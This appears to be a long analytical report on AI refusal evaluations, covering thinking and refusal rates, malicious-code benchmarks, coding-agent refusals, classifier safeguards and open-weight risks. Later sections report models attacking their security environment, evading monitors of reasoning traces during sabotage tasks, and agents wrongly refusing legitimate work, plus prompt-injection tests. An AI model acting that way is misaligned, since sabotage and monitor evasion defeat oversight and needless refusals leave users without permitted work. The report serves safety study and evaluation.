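Safety training probably explains most of the difference between Claude and Qwen3. A model that has learned to apply safety rules in its thinking trace may refuse more accurately when it thinks, while one that learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code may use the trace to work out how to help.

The later Qwen3 models support this explanation. The original Qwen3-235B, which has a thinking switch, gave harmful help on 12.5% of FlagEval's direct prompts with thinking off and 30.0% with it on. Its developers later replaced it with separate thinking and non-thinking models, and the gap disappeared, with rates of 9.2% for the thinking model and 10.0% for the other. In a smaller pair, Qwen3-Next-80B, the thinking model gave harmful help less often on both direct prompts (5.8% against 10.0%) and jailbreak prompts (4.2% against 28.1%). The two models in each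 pair were trained differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking, but they show that a Qwen model can think before it answers without giving more harmful help than its non-thinking counterpart.

The results also depend on the prompts. In the paper by Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 13.6% of the plain requests in StrongREJECT, 45.5% of those in SORRY-Bench, another public set, and 81.7% of a set that an automated method had rewritten to get past refusals. The effect of thinking may also differ between these sets, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in prompts could also explain why Mao and colleagues found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models less safe while Gao and colleagues found the opposite. WildJailbreak's test prompts disguise the request, whereas Gao and colleagues chose prompts from many public collections to cover a range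 of severity.

A model's failure rate without thinking also limits how far thinking can lower it. Opus 4.6 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests without thinking, so thinking could lower its rate by at most 0.47 points. Qwen3-32B started at 30.9%, so its rate could change a lot in either direction. If one study finds a difference of ten points and another finds a fifth of a point, the gap may reflect the models' starting rates as much as the effect of thinking.

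The grading method can make an even larger difference. Ri and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and their figures imply that Qwen3-8B complied with more than 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard to classify answers as harmful or not, and it classified 41.4% of the same model's answers to WildJailbreak prompts as harmful. The two teams didn't use exactly the same prompts, but most of the 40-point gap probably comes from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

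Gao and colleagues measured explicit refusals and risk on the same answers. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B did not explicitly refuse 70.2% of harmful requests, yet the average risk of its answers was only 10.2% of the maximum. They counted refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses answers that steer the user towards something safe without apologising.

The way a study scores answers can change the apparent direction of the effect. Suppose that thinking leads a model to give safe partial answers in place of some flat refusals and some harmful answers. The model may then look less safe if the study counts refusals, but safer if it rates the harm in each answer. Training for safe completions makes safe partial answers more common, so refusal counts are becoming a poorer guide to safety.

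### Losing the off switch

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by running the same models, prompts and graders with thinking on and off, but they can no longer switch thinking on or off in the strongest models.

The comparison had already become less clear with Opus 4.6, when Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how much it thinks about each request. At the default effort level it thinks about most requests, and at lower levels it thinks about fewer. A test of adaptive thinking can therefore include many answers given without thinking, which makes any effect of thinking look smaller.

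If thinking cuts failures from 47 to 26 per 10,000 but the model thinks about only a random half of the requests, the measured rate would be 36.5 and the apparent benefit would be half the true one. In practice the model doesn't choose at random. It may respond to the most blatant requests at once and think about the doubtful ones. The measured rate could then be close to that of thinking every time, because thinking would make little difference to the blatant requests.

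When a model chooses which requests to think about, comparing those requests with the rest doesn't reliably show the effect of thinking. If the model thinks mainly about doubtful requests, it will fail more often when it thinks, even if thinking prevents many failures. Similarly, a hospital's intensive care unit has a higher death rate than its other wards because it treats the sickest patients.

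Researchers can still compare effort levels, but this doesn't measure the effect of switching thinking off, because a model at low effort may still think briefly. If most of the benefit comes from the first few sentences of a reasoning trace, refusal rates would be similar at low and high effort even if thinking mattered a great deal.

### Refusals across model generations

Most of the remaining evidence on the strongest models compares one generation with the next. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of thinking, but they can test the related worry that models refuse less as they become more capable. The results so far vary by developer.

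OpenAI's latest models seem to refuse more often. On the company's own tests of disguised requests for hacking help, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques rather than to the model's greater ability.

However, a single refusal rate may no longer describe such a model. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk. Two people could get different answers to the same request, so a rate measured with an ordinary account is weak evidence of how the model treats a flagged user.

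Google's models also became stricter between two generations in FlagEval's tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 26.7% of direct prompts and 30.2% of jailbreak prompts. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which was much better at solving problems, did so on 6.7% and 3.1%, although FlagEval ran that model only once. DeepSeek's models changed much less on direct prompts. The March 2025 version of V3 gave harmful help on 30.8% of them, the May version of R1 on 30.0%, and V3.1 with thinking off on 28.3%.

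Anthropic reports that, in its standard safety evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it rarely refused harmless ones. It was also slightly more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept users' unverifiable claims of authorisation. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

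The model handled harmful requests better, in both single requests and longer conversations, when Anthropic tested it with the system prompt used on its chat website, claude.ai. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, and this one includes safety rules. The model's parameters were the same, so it could evidently recognise more harmful requests than it declined without the instructions. People who use the model through another company's software, without those instructions, may therefore find it more permissive than claude.ai users do.

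Older Claude models don't show a simple link between ability and refusals either. On the standard test in Anthropic's February 2026 card, Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 98.70% of harmful requests, and the more capable Sonnet 4.5 to 97.95%. Opus 4.6, which is more capable than both, reached 99.64%. On the harder test, Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests, compared with 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. The improvement in Opus 4.6 can't come from a general increase in caution, because it handled harmful requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. Training that teaches a model which details of a request matter seems a more likely cause than ability alone.

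### An independent index

Developers use different prompts and graders, so the refusal rates they report aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, introduced a Safety Index that runs the same tests on models from different developers. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when a user disguises a request. It covered 56 models at launch.

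The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe. The weighting can decide which of two models ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, and another refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 92.5 to 89.5. If refusals count twice as much, the first scores higher, 92.7 to 91.7.

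Artificial Analysis also plots each model's refusal rate against its general intelligence score. The plot can show whether the most capable models refuse more or less often than the others. A difference wouldn't prove that capability is the reason, because the developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training.

Test conditions also differ between commercial and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, where separate filters may block a request that the model would have answered. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters, because a malicious user could do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate what such a user would encounter, but the strongest models are commercial, so part of any link between intelligence and refusals could come from the filters.

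The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out cases where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model handles dual-use requests, such as a security tester's request for code that an attacker could also use.

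## How models respond to requests for malicious code

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that much of the code used in security work is dual-use. Defenders scan networks, adapt exploits and handle malware when they check patches, respond to break-ins and train staff. Attackers can use the same code to enter a system, stay hidden in it and steal passwords.

Code also differs from most other harmful output because the recipient may be able to run it immediately, without first having to turn a written explanation of an attack into something that works. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, conclude that coding models should refuse malicious requests more reliably than general chat models do.

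A coding agent may also never see the whole of a harmful project, because a user can split it into ordinary-looking tasks or ask the agent to add one missing function to an existing program. Suppose a model refuses a project 90% of the time when it sees the full description, but refuses each of its ten parts only 10% of the time. If those refusals are independent, the model completes all ten parts 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the project as a whole. In experiments with MOCHA, a set of prompts that tests this, spreading a request over a conversation lowered refusal rates by up to 54 percentage points.

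### Thirteen collections of prompts

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts, released between July 2023 and October 2025 and ranging in size from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The review left out tests of whether a model writes insecure code for an honest user. PurpCode's training dealt with both malicious requests and insecure code, but the two need different tests because a model should refuse to write malware but not an ordinary web page.

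Even among the thirteen, the tasks vary so much that one model's refusal rates on two of them aren't comparable:

| Collection | What the model has to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | Write malicious code from a description, or translate or complete existing malicious code | 28.71% refused on average |
| RedCode | Carry out risky operations or write harmful software as an agent | More capable models wrote more effective harmful software |
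| CIRCLE | Run code that would use up a computer's processor, memory or disk | 7.1% refused by o4-mini, 0.5% by GPT-4.1 |
| Scam2Prompt | Answer innocent-looking programming requests | 12.7–43.8% of answers contained malicious code, depending on the model |

In Scam2Prompt, the malicious code consisted of links to scam websites, which the models added without being asked. A model should write the program and leave out the link rather than refuse, so its refusal rate would be a poor measure of its safety.

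The collections also differ in how their creators decided what counts as a failure. Some relied on their own judgement or on a language model, while others ran the code or checked it with security tools. None of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of how often independent raters agreed on which answers were refusals. The 40-point gap between two teams' results for Qwen3-8B suggests that the choice of grader can greatly affect results.

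Young and Moody found that most of the collections cover spyware, ransomware, password theft and other familiar types of malware well. Attacks on firmware (the software built into devices), hardware and the software supply chain get far less attention. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in a typical collection and still help with attacks that the collection hardly covers.

### Early results

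*RMCBench* (2024) was the first benchmark built to measure whether models resist requests for malicious code. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4, on 473 prompts. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that described the code in words, but only 11.52% of those that asked them to translate or complete existing malicious code.

The overall rate of 28.71% depends on the benchmark's mix of the two kinds of prompt. The three percentages imply that about 60% of the prompts were descriptions in words. With equal numbers of both kinds, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of 25.9%.

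The gap may exist because a description usually states what the program is for, whereas a model has to infer the purpose of existing code. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness in general requests, where models refused less often if they had to infer the harmful aim. The low refusal rate for existing code matters more now than it did in 2024, because agents spend much of their time changing such code. However, the models that RMCBench tested are several generations old, so its percentages are not a guide to how current models behave.

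RedCode, also from 2024, tested 19 models inside three kinds of agent software. It has 4,050 test cases that require an agent to carry out a risky operation, and 160 prompts requesting malware from eight families. The researchers ran the risky operations in an isolated environment and checked the malware with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious code. They could therefore distinguish agents that refused from agents that tried and failed.

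According to Young and Moody's review, stronger models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software than weaker ones, which is consistent with the later results on exploit writing. The agents also refused risky operations less often when the request was in natural language than when it was in code.

RMCBench found the opposite of RedCode: models refused far more of the requests written in words than of those that included code. Both findings could be correct, because the tasks differed. In RMCBench, the code was existing material for the model to edit. In RedCode, it showed the operation the agent would perform, which may have made the danger easier to see. A general statement such as "models refuse malicious requests less often when they are written as code" therefore means little without a description of the task.

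### Working code and explanations

Many prompt collections mix requests for a working program with requests for an explanation of how an attack works. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separated the two kinds in four collections, arguing that a single refusal rate for both has no clear meaning. It also warned that refusing both kinds could harm education, research and defence, since students and security staff need the explanations.

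The size of the distortion depends on how differently models treat the two kinds of request. Young and Moody describe an unpublished test in which 13 coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If this result is correct, coding models are more willing to provide code than explanations, even though an attacker can use code with less further work. This may be because their training contains many examples of completing programming tasks, since such examples also weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' chat models.

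*Code as a Weapon* extended the separation to 6,675 prompts from eight of the thirteen collections. Five language models, from Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, read every prompt and labelled it "code" if it asked for software that could run, or "knowledge" if it asked for information in words. A label was accepted if at least three of the five models chose it. By this rule, 4,748 prompts were requests for code, 1,923 were requests for knowledge and 4 were undecided.

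These labels make it possible to calculate how much a benchmark's mix of requests for code and explanations affects a model's refusal rate. A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of requests for explanations and 40% of requests for code would refuse 40% of the prompts in RMCBench, which all ask for code. It would refuse 71% of the part of CySecBench that Young and Moody labelled, where 702 of 1,820 prompts ask for code, and 78% of AdvBench, where 123 of 520 do. Someone comparing these rates could mistake differences between the benchmarks for differences between models.

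At least four judges agreed on 95.0% of the prompts. Since judges would sometimes agree by chance, Young and Moody also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between several raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of pairs of judges that agreed, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree if the judges had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. $P_o$ was 0.904. About 71% of the labels were "code", so $P_e$ was about 0.588. Kappa is therefore (0.904 − 0.588)/(1 − 0.588), or about 0.77, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement.

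Kappa is a misleading measure of agreement when nearly every prompt is of one kind. On RMCBench, 97.5% of the pairs agreed, but kappa was slightly below zero because judges who almost always answer "code" would agree that often by chance. Half of the eight collections have this problem, and Young and Moody recommend using the plain rate of agreement for those.

Five commercial models had already labelled 3,133 of the same prompts for the earlier prompt bank. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of these prompts, and to 97.62% of those on which both reached a decision. Young and Moody treat this as strong evidence that the distinction is real and not a quirk of particular judges. The panels were less independent than this suggests, because they received identical instructions with the same eight examples, and both included models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Nobody has compared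 the labels with those of human raters. But most of the prompts are easy to classify, so the labels are probably good enough to separate the two kinds of prompt.

*Code as a Weapon* had the five models label the prompts but did not test how models respond to them. It therefore provides a better tool for measuring refusals, but no refusal rates. During labelling, the service used to access GPT-OSS-120B rejected 123 prompts, 115 of them from AdvBench, apparently because a filter blocked them before they reached the model. A careless tester could count such rejections as refusals by the model, which would distort its refusal rate.

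### Malicious requests to coding agents

More recently, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how the models responded to two sets of 61 security-related requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One set contains requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as those for malware, tools for flooding websites with traffic, or software for monitoring someone without their consent. The other contains requests the models should help with, such as testing a website for flaws or analysing the results of an authorised attack.

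Anthropic ran each request ten times, with Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt but without the outside filters that it may use in its products. The last column of the table adds the share of malicious requests that the model didn't refuse to the share of permitted requests on which it failed to help:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with | Sum of the two failure rates |
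|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 10.3% |

All four models distinguish well between the two sets, with sums far below 100%. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and helped with the most permitted ones, which suggests a more permissive threshold. But the 6.7-point gap between it and Mythos 5.1 is only about four of the 61 requests. Running each request ten times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't add new requests, so a slightly different set could change the ranking.

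The models failed to refuse between 9% and 16% of the malicious requests, many times the rate of unsafe answers that Anthropic found for Opus 4.6 on its general tests. This doesn't prove that Claude models are less safe when asked for code, because the tests use different requests and scoring. The Claude Code test counts refusals, while the general tests count harmless responses, which can include safe partial help. The system card also doesn't grade the code that the models wrote when they didn't refuse, so it's unclear how much of it would have worked.

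The models ranked differently when they were asked to operate a computer. Anthropic also gave them 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, distributing harmful content and large-scale abuse, to carry out through either the computer's graphical interface or its command line. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 each refused 85.71%, and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%. Opus 5 had refused the least in Claude Code, so no single number describes how readily a model refuses malicious work, even for agents from the same developer.

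OpenAI's published refusal rates for its own coding agents are higher than Anthropic's, but the two companies' rates aren't comparable because each wrote its own requests. The *Codex system card* reports that codex-1, the model behind an early version of OpenAI's coding agent, refused 97% of a large set of computer-generated malware requests and 98% of a smaller set chosen by the company's policy experts. The *GPT-5-Codex system card* reports that GPT-5-Codex, the successor to codex-1, refused 100% of the experts' set.

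A high refusal rate isn't always good, because the computer-generated set includes ambiguous and dual-use requests, some of which a model might reasonably answer in part. The rates are therefore easier to interpret alongside results on permitted requests, such as Anthropic's.

OpenAI instead measured how often GPT-5.2-Codex's answers followed its policy. It trained the model to help as much as possible with education and ordinary security work and to withhold practical instructions for abuse. The model followed the policy more often than GPT-5.1 Thinking and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking. OpenAI also observed a small drop in helpfulness on high-risk dual-use requests and very little change on harmless ones.

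### When agents refuse legitimate work

An agent may wrongly refuse a request because of something it found in the files rather than anything the user wrote, and the refusal can leave a job half done. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which tests how well agents carry out machine-learning research, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook files in its own workspace for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them until it had checked them for malware. Those runs typically ended without any edits, and a benchmark that scored only the finished work would have recorded them as a lack of ability.

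An agent that reads a large project has to infer what much of the code is for, so it can mistake harmless code for malicious code or overlook code that is malicious.

According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more of the permitted ones.

The permitted requests that a developer tests may not resemble the work that triggers refusals in practice. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in environments with restricted access and counted how often a refusal message ended a run. This happened 39 times with Opus 5, 7 times each with Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and twice with Opus 4.8. The refusals mostly depended on the content of the tasks. A task that involved assembling proteins led to refusals from every Claude model in the study.

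Opus 5 had the most interrupted runs here but helped with 99.7% of the permitted requests in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested without outside filters, while *Permission Denied* tested the models as customers receive them. Opus 5's most common message referred users to Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, and Fable 5's explicitly named its filters. Whether the model or a filter stopped the work matters little to users, but researchers studying thinking need to know, because thinking can only affect the model's own decision.

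### What is known about thinking and malicious code

Very few published tests seem to compare the same model at different levels of reasoning on requests for malicious code. In the closest example, from Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B helps with one such request at low reasoning effort but refuses at higher effort. They attribute the refusals to a more thorough analysis of what the user wants. They chose the example to illustrate a broader result about inferring users' aims, so it shows that effort can change the outcome but not how often.

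In comparisons between different models, reasoning models don't consistently refuse more or less often than models that answer without reasoning first. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused 54.38% of 320 plain requests for malicious code, while the non-reasoning coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct refused 69.69%. In CIRCLE, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused more often than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, though both rarely refused. The models in each pair were also trained differently, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

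Anthropic reports one test of coding agents with thinking on and off, but it concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Without extra defences, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on and 3.61% with it off. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 0.3% with thinking on and 0.15% with it off.

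The test doesn't show whether thinking makes an agent more likely to refuse malicious work. The differences are small and go in opposite directions, and a filter sent more than half of Opus 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Resisting a stranger's hidden instruction is also a different decision from refusing a user's request.

Experiments that compare a model with and without thinking can easily go wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had allowed thinking. The default had changed, so leaving the thinking option unset no longer turned thinking off. Comparing those runs with the "thinking" runs would have made the effect of thinking look smaller than it was.

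In general refusal tests, thinking reduced unsafe answers in most of Anthropic's comparisons but increased them in several Qwen3 models, so its effect on malicious code probably also depends on a model's safety training. Thinking may help a model work out what a piece of code is for. This could matter most for requests to complete existing programs, which models in RMCBench rarely refused.

But the effect may differ in size when the request is for code, and for a particular model it may even reverse. Most general tests use requests for text, and coding models may respond very differently to a request for code than to a request for an explanation. Most of these tests also score a single answer, whereas an agent complies or refuses at every step, and the purpose of a project may become clear only after the agent has written part of it.

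Anthropic could provide some of the missing evidence with tests it already runs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 can both work with thinking on or off, and their refusal rates on the 112 harmful computer tasks are averages of the two settings. Publishing separate results for each setting, on both these tasks and the Claude Code requests, would show whether thinking changes how these agents respond to malicious requests and whether any improvement comes with less help on legitimate security work.

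## Safeguards placed around the model

Anthropic's recent models failed to refuse between 9% and 16% of malicious requests in Claude Code, and such failures can do more damage as models become more capable. Developers still train the strongest models to refuse, but they now also restrict who may use the models' riskiest abilities and add external classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones.

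### What refusals can't do

Models sometimes fail to refuse even straightforward harmful requests. On Anthropic's standard test of single harmful requests, the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the safety instructions used on claude.ai. The second rate still means about one failure in 213 requests. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing answers about illegal drugs discouraged drug use. Still, one failure in 213 is too many if a single complete answer is enough to cause a disaster.

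Dual-use requests are harder to judge because a criminal needs the same help as a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model can't work out either from the request alone, however long it reasons.

An external classifier is also easier to replace than the model it protects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier in under three weeks after researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

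Anthropic calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth", and doesn't expect any one of them to be perfect. With a model that sometimes fails to refuse and a classifier that sometimes misses, the chance that a harmful answer gets through is

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{model helps}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model helps})$$

If the model helps with 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 2% of those, 0.1% of harmful requests get through. But the two safeguards may fail on the same requests, since wording that makes a request look innocent to the model may also fool the classifier. If the classifier instead misses 20% of the requests that the model helps with, 1% get through.

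### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They have the same parameters but different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its classifiers cover requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

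This arrangement makes mistakes less harmful to honest users, who get a weaker answer instead of none. It also limits what an attacker can gain, because Opus 4.8 was already publicly available.

The biology safeguards are especially broad. Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at practical scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such groups. Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including many from ordinary researchers.

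For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
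| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, responding to an attack | Allow, although some mistakes occur |

Searching for security flaws falls into more than one category. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, since defenders need to fix them, but not flaws that only top experts would normally find. With Fable 5.1, it began letting all users search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers often don't have the source code.

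### The cost of a safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin, citing the model's greater cyber ability, while it worked to make the classifiers more robust and reduce their mistakes.

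Greater ability could justify a wider margin. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others, so it misses 5 harmful requests and blocks about 500 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3%, so it misses 1 and blocks about 3,000. The wide margin therefore blocks about 625 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, which is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more damage than 625 mistaken blocks. A more capable model can give more damaging answers, so it may meet that condition when a weaker model wouldn't.

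Much of the burden falls on people doing defensive work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added when it redeployed Fable 5 would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The effect on particular professions can be much larger. If 3% of sessions were about biology and 90% of those triggered a classifier, compared with 1% of all other sessions, the average would be only 3.7%, even though biologists would lose access to Fable in nine out of ten sessions.

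The safeguards may also affect work unrelated to security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards caused it to score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands. The two models have the same parameters, so the gap can't come from a difference in ability.

Newer safeguards seem to make fewer mistakes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If both claims hold in ordinary use, Anthropic has made the classifiers better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which a narrower margin alone would not do.

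### Access for vetted users

Some professionals do work that Fable blocks, and Anthropic gives some of them access to Mythos instead. Mythos 5 first went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. Life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme for security work. By the release of version 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic was accepting applications for Mythos through both programmes.

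Vetted users still face some restrictions. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with some independent searches for flaws. A company that wants to use the model for clients has to apply separately.

Anthropic also offers some of the model's abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers, including those without direct access to the model. Those without direct access can therefore use the model to find flaws in their code, but can't give it arbitrary tasks.

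A developer can restrict access by identity only if it knows who its users are. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

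### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the company's first model to receive a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

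OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse. It put extra work into Astra's refusals, so they still matter alongside the outside safeguards. It also gave its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk. That could help it catch someone who splits a malicious project into ordinary-looking parts.

Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, like those of Mythos, are not open to everyone. OpenAI planned to offer them first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work. OpenAI uses the name Astra for both restricted and general access, whereas Anthropic has a separately named product for each.

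Refusing harmful requests doesn't prevent harmful actions that no user asked for. OpenAI gave models difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that seems unauthorised.

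Monitoring of this kind depends partly on an informative thinking trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its thinking, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Both companies measured what the models could do when asked, so the results don't show that the models hide their reasoning in normal use.

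OpenAI warns that its safeguards can also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security tasks, long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers leave a dangerous ability in the model and are meant to stop people from using it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, in the hope that the model never acquires the ability. Unlike classifiers, this protection stays with the parameters when someone downloads them.

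The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%.

The removal doubled the new model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reduced the model's gain over its predecessor by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

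The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model can partly rebuild hacking ability from general reasoning and programming skill, since it can test its ideas by running code. Knowledge of security flaws also helps a model write secure code, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the model a worse programmer. However, Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, or the test may mostly measure ordinary programming skill.

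If the inference is right, removing data may work better for abilities that depend on rare facts or laboratory experience, which a model can't get by thinking. Moonshot's result covers only hacking, so it provides no evidence on this point.

### Models that anyone can download

External classifiers run on the developer's computers, where they can check each request before the answer reaches the user. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without them. A company that hosts the model online can add filters, but a malicious user can avoid that service. The developer also can't monitor private copies, close an abusive user's account or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. The only safeguards left are those built into the model's parameters, and the user can alter those through further training.

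Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on December 3, 2026. This measures general ability, and the lag may be longer for particular skills. In an earlier comparison, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for hacking.

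Safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay wider access to a dangerous ability, but a delay can still be useful. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Project Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. Three months may be enough time to fix a popular browser that updates itself, but far too little for hospital equipment or industrial machinery that owners rarely update.

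Better open-weight models also change which restrictions are worthwhile. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Under a rule like that, each stronger open-weight release should leave fewer flaws in the blocked category. Blocking searches for flaws that an open-weight model can find would inconvenience defenders, while attackers could run the open-weight model instead.
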